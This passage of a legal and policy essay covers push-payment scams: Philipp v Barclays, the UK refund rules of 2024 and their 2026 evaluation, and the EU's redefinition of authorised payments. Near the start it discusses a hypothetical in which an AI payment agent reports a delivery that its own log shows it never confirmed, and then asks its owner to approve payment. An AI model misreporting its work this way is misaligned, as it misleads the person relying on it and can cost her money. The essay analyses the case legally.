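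For the bank, then, her click does turn the first case into the second, but only for the payment she approved. If she agreed to pay the timber merchant and the bookkeeper then sent the money to himself, she never approved that payment. (If she approved a payment only after he had made it, the separate rules on ratification would apply.) Her click also does not protect the person who deceived her. Barclays escaped liability as an innocent party to someone else's fraud. A company whose software wrote a misleading approval request is in a different position, and *Philipp* did not decide what it owes.

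An AI agent is not a legal agent in the ordinary sense. Leggatt bases an agent's authority on agreement with the principal, and infers that the agent must be honest from what the two can be presumed to have agreed. Software cannot make an agreement or owe anyone a duty, so the owner cannot directly apply the argument that an agent had no authority to defraud her. A court might instead treat a payment order from the software as the owner's own order, sent through a tool. She could then lose the protection she would have had against a dishonest bookkeeper, even if she had never clicked anything.

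Treating the software as a legal agent would not help her much in the workshop cases either. Versions A and B involve innocent errors, and the *Quincecare* duty concerns dishonest agents, not careless or mistaken ones. Version C comes closest to dishonesty, because the agent reported a delivery although its log showed it had found no delivery note. But the bank saw neither the report nor the log, so it had no reason to ask questions.

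If courts did apply the rule for human agents to software, an AI agent's request for approval could leave its owner worse off. Once she approved a payment she might have challenged as unauthorised, it would count as her own instruction, even if the request contained no useful information. Similarly, Barclays' calls to Mrs Philipp confirmed that she wanted to make the payments, which helped the bank in court, but did not correct her belief that the accounts were safe.

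The Australian judge's example of the burning platform may be more useful here than the rules on authority. In it, someone carrying out an order knows a fact that would change the mind of the person who gave it. In version C, the bank did not know that the delivery note was missing, but the software had that information when it asked the owner to approve the payment.

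## October 2024: the UK requires refunds

Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had a legal duty to refund most victims of APP scams. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 required the Payment Systems Regulator to create this duty, known as the reimbursement requirement, but left most of the details to the regulator. The regulator required Pay.UK to add refund rules to the Faster Payments rulebook. That rulebook binds only firms with a direct connection to the system, so the regulator separately directed the other firms to comply. The Bank of England adopted almost the same rules for CHAPS, which consumers sometimes use for large or urgent payments.

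### What counts as a scam

The binding definition is in the Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Requirement 1 (July 2024)* (2024). A payment is part of an APP scam if it meets all of these conditions:

- A person "uses a fraudulent or dishonest act or course of conduct".
- That conduct serves to "manipulate, deceive or persuade" a consumer into transferring money.
- The money goes from the consumer's account to an account she does not control.
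- Either the money goes to someone she did not mean to pay, or it serves a different purpose from the one she had in mind.

Mr B's transfer to a "safe" account meets the first half of the last condition, and Mr S's payment for the motorhome meets the second half.

The definition requires a dishonest person, and the 2023 Act also refers to payments made after "fraud or dishonesty". An honest mistake is not enough, however badly it misleads the payer, so version B of the workshop case would fall outside the definition. The dishonest person must be someone other than the claimant, because a consumer who is party to the fraud has no claim.

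"Consumer" here also includes charities with an annual income below £1 million and businesses that have fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. A small furniture workshop would probably qualify.

### From the report to the refund

A claim goes through these steps:

1. The victim tells her own bank, the paying firm, about the scam and identifies at least one payment. The firm can reject a claim that arrives more than 13 months after the last payment, the same limit that applies to unauthorised payments.
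2. The paying firm notifies the receiving firm within two hours, while there may still be money in the fraudster's account to freeze.
3. The paying firm assesses the claim. The receiving firm can submit evidence, but has no say in the decision.
4. The paying firm refunds the victim within five business days or rejects the claim, and gives its reasons in writing. It can pause this deadline while it waits for information, for example about whether the victim is vulnerable. However often it does so, it must close the claim by the end of the 35th business day after the report.
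5. Once it has paid the refund, the paying firm can claim half of the required amount from the receiving firm, which has five business days to pay.

The regulator allowed the pauses because the receiving firm may hold important evidence. It added the final deadline so that firms could not use the pauses to keep victims waiting indefinitely.

A victim who disagrees with the decision can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. This gives the paying firm a reason to be careful about refusing. If it refuses a claim and the ombudsman later orders a refund, it normally bears the whole cost instead of recovering half from the receiving firm, because the receiving firm owes nothing once the paying firm has closed the claim.

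The paying firm may deduct an excess of up to £100 from each claim and need not refund more than £85,000. The table shows how these rules divide a loss.

| Loss | Refund | Paying firm's share | Receiving firm's share | Left with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000, with the full excess | £9,900 | £4,950 | £4,950 | £100 |
| £10,000, if the paying firm waives the excess | £10,000 | £5,050 | £4,950 | Nothing |
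| £100,000, ignoring the excess | £85,000 | £42,500 | £42,500 | £15,000 |

In the second case, the paying firm bears the full £100 it chose not to deduct, because the receiving firm's share is calculated as if the full excess had been deducted. In the third, the paying firm could refund the remaining £15,000, but entirely at its own expense.

If the receiving firm recovers some of the money after the victim has received her refund, the two firms divide it equally until each has recouped its own payment. The victim gets only what is left. In the £100,000 case, she would receive none of the recovered money until the firms had got back their £85,000.

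### Why two firms pay, and why the victim may bear £100

The equal split is meant to give both firms a reason to prevent fraud. The paying firm can question or stop a suspicious payment, and the receiving firm can block the account the payment goes to, which it previously had less reason to do. In slides for the industry, the Payment Systems Regulator (2024) called the two firms "equally responsible" for the cost of refunds.

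The split does not depend on what either firm did, so a receiving firm that checked its customer thoroughly pays the same share as one that ignored obvious warning signs. But a fixed split means the firms do not have to argue over fault in every case, and each can still lower its costs by preventing scams.

The Payment Systems Regulator intended the excess to reduce moral hazard, because it thought customers would be more careful if they stood to lose a little. It capped the excess at £100 to limit the harm to victims. There is no minimum claim, but a firm that always deducts the full £100 will pay nothing on losses of £100 or less. One consumer group warned that the excess would give firms less reason to check small payments.

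### The £85,000 limit and the industry's objections

The regulator's original proposal, in September 2022, had no upper limit, in line with the voluntary code. Payment firms objected to unlimited liability, and in December 2023 the regulator set a maximum of £415,000 per claim. It cut the maximum to £85,000 less than two weeks before the rules took effect.

The main objection came from smaller payment firms, including electronic money institutions, which hold customers' money and make payments but are not banks. They feared that large refunds could make some of them insolvent. A single fraud could cost more than the minimum capital the law required some of them to hold. The firms also expected investors to avoid UK payment companies.

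In *Fighting authorised push payment scams* (2023), its December decision, the Payment Systems Regulator replied that firms could lower their liability by improving their fraud controls, and that the policy was proportionate. It promised to monitor large scams before the start date. The industry had more success with its objections to the timetable. The regulator had first proposed to start in April 2024, but moved the date to October after most industry representatives said April was impractical.

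In September 2024 the regulator consulted for two weeks on the lower limit. *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) reports that 120 of the 147 responses favoured keeping £415,000, including all 100 from individual consumers. Firms and other organisations were evenly divided. The consumer group Which? called the proposal "a significant U-turn" in its response, *PSR consultation on Faster Payments APP scams*.

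The regulator based its case for the £85,000 limit partly on new data. In 2023, cases above that amount made up 0.2 per cent of APP scams by number and 19 per cent by value, compared with an earlier estimate of 25 per cent. Because victims of larger scams would still get the first £85,000 back, the limit would leave only about 10 per cent of the total money lost unrefunded. The public also knew the figure as the amount of a customer's deposits that the UK then protected if a bank failed.

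The evidence about insolvency was much weaker. The Payment Systems Regulator admitted that it had been given no new evidence of how likely insolvency was, and said it was taking a precautionary approach. It had heard the same objection before it chose £415,000. Its one new reason for concern was that almost all of the 411 scams above £85,000 that firms had reported involved several payments. A cap on the size of each transfer would therefore have done less to prevent them than the regulator had previously thought.

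Some industry bodies wanted an even lower limit of £30,000. The regulator refused, because that limit would have left more than 17 per cent of losses by value outside the scheme.

A victim who loses more than £85,000 can ask the ombudsman to order further compensation if a firm was at fault. The ombudsman could award up to £430,000 against each firm, so the regulator calculated that a victim could in theory recover £945,000 in total. But she would have to know about this route and prove her case. The regulator also acknowledged that most such complaints are against the paying firm, so the receiving firm has less reason to stop the largest scams than it would have had under the higher limit.

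Some critics still worried about moral hazard. The law firm HSF Kramer's *Tackling APP fraud in the UK* (2024) noted that other countries were looking at "less potentially morally hazardous approaches". Some firms similarly argued that the lower limit would make customers take more care, because they might not get everything back. The regulator doubted that a limit of £85,000 rather than £415,000 would make customers much more careful, because they often cannot tell that someone is deceiving them. This is a good answer on the size of the limit, but it also casts doubt on how much a £100 excess can achieve.

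### Payments outside the rules

The rules apply only when both accounts are in the UK and the money moves over Faster Payments or CHAPS, so payments abroad are excluded. The equal split would be hard to apply to them anyway, because the UK regulator has no power to make a foreign bank pay half. Where the people live doesn't matter, so a payment to a fraudster abroad can still qualify if it goes to an account with a UK sort code.

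A payment to an account the victim controls does not qualify for a refund either, because she still has the money when it arrives. The Payment Systems Regulator defines control as being able to access the account and make payments from it, so a payment into an account that a fraudster opened in her name can still qualify if the fraudster keeps the login details.

Many scams move money through more than one account. Suppose a fraudster persuades someone to move £20,000 from her bank to her own account at a second payment firm, and then to him. The first transfer does not qualify for a refund because it goes to her own account, but the second can, and she would claim from the second firm. If the second account is at a cryptocurrency exchange and she sends him cryptocurrency, she cannot claim for that transfer either, because it does not use a payment system that the rules cover.

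The rules exempt credit unions, municipal banks and national savings banks. Their customers can usually send money only to accounts they have nominated in advance, which makes scams rare. In 2022 only three credit unions received money from reported APP scams, in 41 cases worth about £17,000 in total, so the Payment Systems Regulator considered the cost of compliance out of proportion to the problem. The rules also exclude payments for unlawful purposes.

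Disputes with genuine sellers fall outside the rules because consumer law already provides remedies for them. The boundary depends on the seller's honesty, which the buyer may be unable to judge. A customer might pay a builder a deposit for work that is never done. If the builder never intended to do the work, the payment is part of a scam. If he intended to do it but went out of business first, she has a civil dispute and no right to a refund from her bank.

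### The consumer standard of caution

A paying firm can refuse an otherwise valid claim if the victim was grossly negligent in failing to meet the "consumer standard of caution". The Payment Systems Regulator defines the standard in *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023), which lists four duties:

- to have regard to warnings from her payment firm, the police or the National Crime Agency;
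- to report the scam promptly once she knows or suspects that it has happened;
- to answer reasonable requests for information about her claim;
- to agree to let the firm report the scam to the police, or to report it herself if the firm asks.

Only the duty to heed warnings applies before customers pay. The rules do not require them to phone a supplier, open an invoice or check a seller's history. The Payment Systems Regulator dropped the voluntary code's "reasonable basis" test and barred firms from adding duties through their own terms.

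The regulator also decided that a warning counts only if it concerns the particular customer and payment and makes clear how likely a scam is. A firm can no longer refuse a refund merely because it displayed a general warning that appears with every transfer.

A customer can have regard to a good warning without obeying it, as long as she takes it into account before deciding. If she goes ahead with the payment, the firm must consider how specific and certain the warning was, how complex the scam was, and whether she was under the fraudster's influence. It must also consider whether it should have stopped the payment itself.

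A customer who breaches one of these duties is still entitled to a refund unless the firm proves gross negligence. In a letter to consumer groups, the Payment Systems Regulator (2023) called this standard "a very high bar". For example, a customer who reports late because she went to the police first has not been grossly negligent.

The standard does not apply to a vulnerable customer whose vulnerability materially affected her ability to protect herself from the scam. The firm also cannot deduct an excess from her refund, but the £85,000 limit still applies. A customer is vulnerable if her personal circumstances make her especially susceptible to harm, and this can be temporary. Bereavement might qualify if it left her less able to resist a particular fraudster. Firms must also consider whether someone who repeatedly falls for similar scams is vulnerable rather than careless.

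Braithwaite criticises this arrangement as too complicated. Fraudsters succeed by manipulating people, so she expects many victims to count as vulnerable, which would mean the standard rarely applies. She also sees little point in applying a gross negligence test to the duty to involve the police. It would be simpler to make cooperation a condition of the refund, with exceptions for people who have good reason to be afraid. This criticism is persuasive for the duties that arise after the payment. The duty to heed warnings is harder to replace with a simple condition, because it depends on what the customer understood at the time.

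### Would Mrs Philipp get a refund today?

Mrs Philipp would still have no right to a refund under these rules, because she sent both payments to the United Arab Emirates. The law the Supreme Court applied in her case would still govern those payments.

If the fraudster had used UK accounts instead, her two payments would have formed a single claim for £700,000, of which she could have recovered at most £85,000. She would have lost the other £615,000 unless Barclays agreed to pay more or the ombudsman found a firm at fault. Under the £415,000 limit, she would have lost £285,000.

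Barclays might also have refused to refund anything. Five days before the first payment, a detective who had looked into the case gave the couple a very specific warning, telling them in person that she believed someone was defrauding them. The regulator added police warnings to the standard of caution in December 2023, after consulting on a version that covered only warnings from payment firms.

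But Barclays would have had to prove gross negligence. The fraudster had already persuaded the couple not to trust the police, and the guidance treats that kind of influence as a reason not to blame the customer. The influence might also have been evidence that Mrs Philipp was vulnerable, in which case the standard would not have applied. The bank's calls would have counted against her only if staff had told her how likely a scam was, and the two sides disagree about whether staff gave any warning.

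### The payment is still authorised

The reimbursement requirement changes who bears the loss, but the payment still counts as authorised. A payment qualifies for reimbursement only if the customer authorised it, which the Payment Systems Regulator defines as giving "explicit consent" to its execution. A deceived customer who presses "confirm" meets that test, as she does under the UK 2017 Regulations.

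A victim cannot use the new rules if a fraudster takes control of her account and sends the money himself. The payment may be unauthorised, in which case she would claim under the 2017 Regulations instead. If an accountant or lawyer sends a payment for her, the Payment Systems Regulator says it can qualify as long as she personally authorised it.

The two women who received almost identical phone calls would therefore still have different rights. Mrs E, whose caller made the transfer himself, would be entitled to a refund with no upper limit, normally by the end of the next business day. Ms L, who made the transfer herself, could now claim a refund too, but her bank would have five business days to pay, could deduct £100 and could limit the refund to £85,000.

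Treating the payment as authorised also leaves the ruling in *Philipp* unchanged. A bank that follows a deceived customer's instruction still does what its contract requires, and the refund does not compensate for a mistake by the bank. Where the refund rules do not apply, as with a payment abroad or the part of a loss above the limit, the customer is in the position the Supreme Court described. If Parliament had classed these payments as unauthorised, the paying firm would have had to refund the whole sum.

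The Supreme Court had declined to add to the bank's contract a duty to protect deceived customers. The regulator instead required firms to add a right to a refund to their contracts by 9 April 2025, so that a customer can enforce it in court like any other term.

The Payment Systems Regulator can change the limit, the maximum excess and the standard of caution without a new Act of Parliament. In March 2025 the government announced plans to abolish the regulator and transfer its functions, including these powers, to the Financial Conduct Authority. Doing so requires legislation.

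## 2024 to 2026: what the UK refund rules did

Before the refund rules began, payment firms predicted that customers would become careless and firms would leave the market, while consumer groups predicted better fraud controls. The Payment Systems Regulator hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to study the rules' first year. Its *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies*, published on 1 July 2026, was cautiously favourable. Frontier found that losses had fallen, victims were getting more of their money back, and the estimated benefits were somewhat larger than the costs.

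### A comparison with 2023

Twenty-three payment firms, which handle 95 per cent of Faster Payments, had to supply monthly records for April 2023 to September 2025. The evaluators also held 25 interviews with payment firms, consumer groups and others, and received 15 replies to a voluntary survey.

The refund rules applied to the whole market on the same day, so the evaluators could not run the best test, which would have compared firms that had to pay refunds with similar firms that did not. Instead, they compared the period from October 2024 with April to December 2023, before firms knew the final rules. They treated the nine months in between as a transition, when firms may already have been preparing.

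This method cannot separate the effect of the refund rules from that of other changes. Confirmation of Payee, the service that checks the payee's name, reached more firms in October 2023 and October 2024, but it probably explains little of the result because the largest banks had introduced it from 2020. A law that let firms hold suspicious payments for longer is harder to rule out because it took effect on 30 October 2024, three weeks after the refund rules. But losses might have risen without the rules, since online payments are growing and AI tools help fraudsters deceive people. In that case, a comparison with 2023 understates the rules' effect.

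### Falling losses, rising claims

The evaluators dated each loss by when the victim paid, not when the victim reported it. Some victims of recent scams had not yet noticed them, which would have made recent months look better than they were. To make the periods comparable, the evaluators counted only scams reported within six months. These made up 80 per cent of reported losses in the 2023 period.

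Frontier Economics then fitted a statistical model to the monthly totals. It estimated that losses after the rules began were £6.1 million a month lower than in an average month in 2023, a fall of about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. The model adjusted separately for the transition and for each month from June to September, when losses peak. Other assumptions about when firms started preparing gave falls of between £5.5 million and £7 million a month. Losses fell more sharply relative to the amount of money people were sending, from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent.

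The last few months of data may be incomplete, because firms supplied their records in December 2025, when scams from late that summer had not yet had six months to surface. The full report ends the comparison in September 2025, which could exaggerate the decline. The webinar slides, Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), end it in June, which would avoid the problem.

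The evaluators also estimated 34,800 fewer scams a year, but this improvement was less steady. Scam payments fell from 39,600 a month to an average of 34,700, then rose to 44,600 in June 2025, above their 2023 peak. Most of the increase came from low-value scams, especially fake sales of goods. Some firms said fraudsters had begun asking victims for several small payments because large ones triggered checks.

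The banking industry's figures seem to show the opposite trend. UK Finance recorded £576 million of APP fraud in 2025, 19 per cent more than in 2024. It counts a loss when the bank closes the claim, so a scam from 2023 can appear in its figures for 2025. In its response to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) objected that recording losses by transaction date gives an incomplete picture, because victims of investment and romance scams may not realise the deception for months or years. Romance scam victims make 9.7 payments on average before they find out.

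Frontier Economics had already found in the evaluation that the two sets of data agree once they use the same dates. When it sorted its own data by date of claim, losses in the second half of 2025 were 20 per cent higher than in the second half of 2023. UK Finance's figures, with investment scams removed, rose by 21 per cent. The date of the scam is better for judging a rule with a fixed starting date, because new fraud controls cannot stop a payment already made.

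But late reports of investment scams do not fully explain the difference. Claims still rose by about a fifth after the evaluators removed investment scams, which have the longest delays, from UK Finance's figures. Romance scams, other late reports and the increase in small scams during 2025 may account for the rest. The evaluators also accept that they cannot yet say what happened to investment scams, which made up 29 per cent of losses in April 2023. The 21 per cent fall is therefore good evidence only about scams that victims discover fairly quickly.

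The delay can also leave victims without a refund. Refundee, a company that makes claims for victims, supplied data on 594 investment scams suggesting that people take up to 18 months on average to report them. Its clients may not be typical, but someone who reports a scam 18 months after their last payment has missed the 13-month deadline for a refund. One year of data could not show how many people the deadline will exclude.

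### The firms with the worst records improved most

The evaluators credit the refund rules mainly because losses fell furthest where the rules put firms under most pressure. In 2023, the firms with the worst records received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as those with the best. The five worst then cut their rates by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five best cut theirs by at most 23 per cent and some did not improve. The pattern was similar for outgoing payments, where the five worst firms cut their rates by 43 to 88 per cent and changes at the five best ranged from a 36 per cent fall to a 64 per cent rise.

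Other factors could explain part of this pattern. A firm that had an unusually bad nine months in 2023 would probably have improved anyway. Firms with weak controls also had more room to improve, and some were already under pressure from the Financial Conduct Authority.

The interviews strengthen the case for the refund rules. One firm that had never joined the voluntary code said the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to review its fraud controls, and called the rules "the main driver behind the investment". It began holding risky payments and monitoring incoming money more closely, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms that had signed the code were already refunding many victims, and described smaller changes to their checks on outgoing payments.

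The incentive was new for receiving firms, even those that had signed the code, because they had generally paid nothing towards refunds. One large signatory introduced a new system for detecting mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and move stolen money. It might have done this eventually, but it said the equal split of refund costs gave staff "greater ammunition" when they asked for funding. This is the evaluation's most relevant finding on who should pay when someone is deceived, because firms that had little to lose from a deception took more care once they had to share the cost.

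Publicity seems to have had much less effect. Since October 2023 the regulator has published figures comparing the largest banking groups' records on fraud and refunds. Most interviewees mentioned the figures only when prompted, and customers showed no clear sign of leaving the banks that did badly.

Preventing a payment still works much better than trying to get the money back afterwards. In the first year, sending firms recovered only 16 per cent of the money in refundable claims.

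### Fraud moved to payments outside the rules

Some of the fraud may have moved to payments to foreign accounts, which the refund rules do not cover. UK consumers' losses from APP scams that used foreign accounts were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, while cases rose from 3,200 to 11,900. Most people the evaluators interviewed thought fraudsters were changing their methods.

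The timing fits that account, but nobody knows how much of the £39 million increase the rules caused. Better controls may also have stopped some foreign payments.

Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew too, from roughly £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. The refund rules are less likely to have caused this growth, because it began before the regulator had settled them, and losses dipped slightly after they took effect. Many firms also include these scams in their general figures, so the 21 per cent fall already accounts for much of the increase.

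Scams between two accounts at the same firm, which do not pass through Faster Payments, rose from under 2,000 cases to nearly 18,000, though most of the new cases seem to have involved small sums. Unauthorised fraud hardly changed, going from £709 million in 2023 to £703 million in 2025, so criminals do not seem to have returned in large numbers to stealing login and card details.

### Why there are three refund rates

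Official accounts of the rules give three different refund rates: 65, 88 and 97 per cent. They differ mainly in which losses they include.

The 65 per cent figure is Frontier Economics' estimate for January to September 2025, up from 54 per cent before the rules. It is the share refunded of all losses in claims that firms confirmed as APP scams. Those losses include money that firms did not have to refund, such as the £100 excess and amounts above £85,000. At many firms, they also include payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and to the victim's own accounts elsewhere.

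The 88 per cent figure comes from the Payment Systems Regulator's dashboard (2026), which covers the 18 months to March 2026. Firms refunded £316 million in that period. To calculate the rate, the regulator divides refunds by the value of claims that firms accepted at least in part. Firms accepted 301,500 of about 438,300 claims, so nearly a third of claims have no effect on this rate.

In its statement on the evaluation, the Payment Systems Regulator describes the 97 per cent figure as the rate for claims "in-scope of the policy" but gives no calculation. The figure may leave out the parts of accepted claims that firms did not have to refund. In its notes to the dashboard, the regulator says that excluding some of those amounts could raise the 88 per cent figure.

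An invented example shows how one bank could report all three rates. Its customers lose £100,000 to scams and it refunds £65,000, or 65 per cent. It rejects claims worth £26,000, so it refunds 88 per cent of the remaining £74,000. Of that £74,000, £7,000 is excesses, amounts above the limit and payments that do not qualify, so the bank refunds 97 per cent of the £67,000 it owes. The 65 per cent rate is the most useful for judging how well victims are protected and, on this reading, the 97 per cent rate is the most useful for judging whether the bank obeyed the rules.

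The increase from 54 to 65 per cent is somewhat uncertain because the evaluators had to use different records for refunds before and after the rules began. UK Finance's figures for personal accounts show a fall, from 68 per cent of losses returned in 2023 to 64 per cent in 2025. Frontier Economics attributes the different starting points partly to how each source treats cryptocurrency scams, recovered money and transfers within one firm. The improvement is clearest at firms that had not signed the voluntary code, where the refund rate rose from 16 to 35 per cent.

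### Who gained and who paid

Firms' total spending on refunds stayed about the same, because losses fell and firms refunded a larger share of them. Their other costs rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, of which £31 million to £42 million went on preventing fraud and the rest on handling claims and reporting. The estimate is rough because it scales up answers from 17 firms, which found it hard to separate the cost of the rules from what they would have spent anyway.

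The table sets these costs against the benefits, in millions of pounds a year.

| Effect | Consumers | Payment firms | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams prevented | +34 | +39 | +73 |
| Larger share of losses refunded | +39 | −39 | 0 |
| Prevention and administration | 0 | −44 to −56 | −44 to −56 |
| Net effect | +73 | −44 to −56 | +17 to +29 |

The £73 million in the first row is the fall in scam losses. At the old refund rate, victims would have borne £34 million of those losses and firms £39 million. The £73 million in the last row is the total gain to consumers, which is the £34 million they no longer lose plus £39 million in extra refunds. The two totals match because firms paid out as much in extra refunds as they saved through prevention. Adding them together would double-count the benefit, since the extra refunds only move money from firms to victims.

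The calculation behind the net benefit of £17 million to £29 million leaves out two possible effects. If scams that take longer to surface fell as much as the others, the benefit rises by £18 million. If the rules caused the whole increase in scams through foreign accounts, the benefit falls by £39 million. With both adjustments, the result is between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the rules were probably worthwhile, because fraud would otherwise have grown. That is plausible, but the evaluators could not measure how much fraud would have grown without the rules.

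None of these sums include distress. In a survey for the regulator, 85 per cent of victims reported lasting effects, such as trusting other people less. The sums also omit the inconvenience to customers when firms delayed or questioned their legitimate payments.

The evaluators found no clear evidence that the rules had driven firms out of the market. Refund costs fell, or rose by less than 0.5 per cent of revenue, at most of the firms they could check. Three firms had larger increases, the largest being 2.6 per cent of revenue. Effects on competition and investment could take longer than a year to appear.

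### Did customers become less careful?

The regulator said there is "no evidence" of the reckless behaviour some had predicted. Ramsey reports in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* that the consumer group Which? drew the same conclusion. The evidence makes a sudden collapse in caution unlikely, but most of the available measures could easily miss a smaller change.

One measure of how careful customers are is how often firms refuse refunds because of carelessness. According to the regulator's dashboard, firms refused 3 per cent of claims on this ground over the 18 months, and 2 per cent in early 2026. But there is no earlier rate to compare this with, and because firms must prove gross negligence, they often have to refund customers they consider careless. Among firms that refused claims on this ground, the most common reason was that the customer had not answered questions about her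 claim, which is weak evidence of how careful she was when she paid.

Repeat claims are another possible sign. The share of claims from people who had claimed before was rising, but the increase began before the rules and did not speed up afterwards. The data also miss anyone who claimed from two different firms.

Opinions differed on whether refunds had made people careless. Consumer groups saw "no evidence whatsoever" of widespread carelessness. One payment firm argued that someone buying expensive trainers from a stranger online no longer had any reason to check the seller, but admitted it could not prove that refunds had changed behaviour. Several interviewees expected any carelessness to show up first in small purchases, and payments in purchase scams rose by more than 10 per cent. That rise could reflect carelessness, but it could also reflect fraudsters' reported switch to smaller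 sums. Across all types of scam, scam payments fell from 122 to 90 per million Faster Payments.

Customers might also invent scams to claim refunds. Among 18 firms, suspected cases rose from 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but all of the increase came from the medium and large firms that had not signed the voluntary code. By value, firms rejected only 0.5 per cent of claims as false, although false claims are hard to prove.

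Low awareness may explain why customers changed so little. In a January 2025 survey, three months after the rules began, only 24 per cent of consumers knew about them. People are unlikely to take more risks because of a rule they have never heard of, so the first year was a weak test of moral hazard. Awareness may grow as more victims receive refunds. In the same survey, 53 per cent of people who had received a refund were confident of getting their money back if they were defrauded again, compared with 25 per cent of those who had never been victims. Moral hazard depends on that confidence, although being confident of a refund does not in itself make someone careless.

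Low awareness also keeps many victims from asking for their money back. Only 51 per cent of those surveyed had tried to get a refund. Of those who had not, 45 per cent did not realise they could recover the money or thought it was impossible. All three refund rates are based only on claims that customers made, so even the 65 per cent figure overstates the share of all stolen money that victims get back.

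### Different banks, different results

Refund rates still ranged from 21 per cent of losses at one firm to 94 per cent at another. The firms that had signed the voluntary code, and TSB, which had offered its own refund guarantee, all refunded a larger share than any other firm. Some of the gap comes from differences in record-keeping and in the scams customers fall for. A firm whose customers often buy cryptocurrency will have more losses that the rules do not cover.

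Firms also make different decisions about similar claims:

- One firm refused 28 per cent of claims by value for lack of care, while most larger firms refused fewer than 1 per cent or none.
- Firms classed between 2 and 38 per cent of claimants as vulnerable, which protects them from the excess and from refusal for lack of care.
- Firms that had signed the code deducted an excess from 53 per cent of claims, compared with 93 per cent at other firms.
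- Five firms rejected about 20 per cent of claims by value as disputes with genuine sellers, while others rejected 2 per cent or less.

One consumer group described two cases with the same facts in which one bank paid within five days and the other refused. The workshop owner in version A might get back all of her £4,000, all but £100 of it, or nothing, depending on where she banks.

Victims of the largest scams also depend on their bank choosing to refund losses above the £85,000 limit. In the first year, firms accepted 108 claims above the limit. They did not have to refund £8.2 million of this money but chose to pay £2.9 million of it. Under the earlier limit of £415,000, victims would have received another £4.9 million, far less than the £30 million a year the regulator had predicted. The £4.9 million figure may grow as victims discover large investment scams.

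The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 on making decisions more consistent. The consultation will cover possible guidance on the standard of caution, payments between a customer's own accounts, and disputes with sellers. The regulator also planned to discuss the 13-month deadline and some types of investment scam with firms and consumer groups over the summer. It expects to announce its decisions in May 2027.

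## 2023 to 2026: the EU redefines an authorised payment

The UK made payment firms refund deceived customers without changing what counts as an authorised payment, but in the EU that definition was in dispute. Under the EU's directive of 2015, the source of the UK 2017 Regulations, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. The directive does not settle how much payers must understand before their agreement counts as consent. Each country puts the directive into its own law, and national courts and complaints bodies have answered this question differently.

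### What consent meant under the 2015 directive

Van Praag, Steennot, Eidsand Kjørven and colleagues (2025), legal scholars from five countries, describe three possible readings in *Authorised Push Payment Fraud*:

- The payer consents if she tells her firm to send a certain amount to a certain account, even if somebody tricked her into it.
- She consents only if she understood that her actions would cause a payment.
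- She consents only if she meant to pay that particular payee, and for the right reason.

Norway is outside the EU but applies EU payments law. The Norwegian complaints body has consistently held that a payment is authorised only if the payer knows she is starting a transfer to someone else. So a customer who sends money to a "safe account" she believes is her own has not authorised the transfer. The body saw no reason to treat someone tricked into revealing her security details better than someone tricked into moving the money herself. Which? had made the same point about Mrs E and Ms L.

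Swedish decisions depend mainly on the outward act of approval, apparently with some allowance for physical threats. The Danish complaints body takes a similar view, though scholars dispute that view and a case in Copenhagen is testing it.

The Dutch Institute for Financial Disputes first decided that a customer had authorised payments because he had authenticated them himself. Its appeal body later held that the payments were unauthorised, because a fraudster had tricked him into making them and he had never intended to transfer any money.

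A customer who had authorised the payment could still argue that her bank had broken a duty of care under national law. Most Belgian legal writers think the directive rules this out, citing decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, against competing national rules on liability. One chamber of the Brussels commercial court nevertheless applied the duty of care in 2023, and another refused to in 2024. Dutch courts accept such claims in principle, but customers rarely win because they must show that the bank actually knew something was wrong. In the few successful cases, the customer had reported the fraud and the bank had been slow to prevent further losses.

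### Consent on "manipulated premises"

In June 2023 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a Payment Services Regulation ("the EU Regulation") to replace much of the directive. A regulation applies directly in every member state, which leaves less room for national differences. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, must both approve it. Their negotiators reached a deal on 27 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council reached agreement on Payment Services Regulation*. The full agreed text is in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

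Article 49 keeps consent as the test, and the customer must still give it in the form agreed with her payment firm. Under a new paragraph, 1a, a payment is unauthorised if a third party starts or changes it without the customer's consent, for example with login details he obtained by fraud. This covers Mrs E, whose caller made the transfer himself. It would also cover a payment order in which a fraudster changed the account number after the customer had approved it.

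Paragraph 1a does not obviously help a customer who makes the payment herself because of a lie. In version A of the workshop case, the fraudster altered an invoice before any payment order existed, and the bank received exactly the order the owner had approved. (Whether an AI agent could itself count as the "third party" is a separate question.)

The legislators discuss deception in recital 79. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law's purpose, and courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them. The legislators accept that a customer may authorise a payment on "manipulated premises affecting the integrity of the consent", and say that courts should consider the conditions in which she consented when they decide whether she authorised the payment.

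A court that favoured the Norwegian approach could cite this in support. But the recital describes the manipulated payment as one that "may indeed have been authorised", and Article 59 gives a right to a refund for "fraudulent authorised" payments. If deception alone made a payment unauthorised, victims could already claim under the ordinary rules, and Article 59 would be almost redundant. The better reading is that a deceived customer who knowingly makes a payment has authorised it. Harder cases remain open, such as a customer who does not realise she is paying anyone.

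The legislators conclude in the same recital that limiting refunds to unauthorised payments is no longer possible. They also reject a refund for every fraud as disproportionate and very costly for payment firms, and warn that it might cause moral hazard. Frontier Economics' evaluation of the UK rules gives some reason to doubt these objections, but it appeared only in July 2026, after the EU negotiators had settled their text.

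### Refunds when the fraudster poses as the bank

Article 59 gives a full refund to one group of deceived customers. Van Praag and colleagues think the Commission took the idea from the Netherlands, where banks agreed in 2020 to compensate victims of fraudsters who posed as their bank. A customer qualifies under the agreed text if she meets these conditions:

- She is a consumer. The legislators reason that businesses can normally judge the risk of fraud better.
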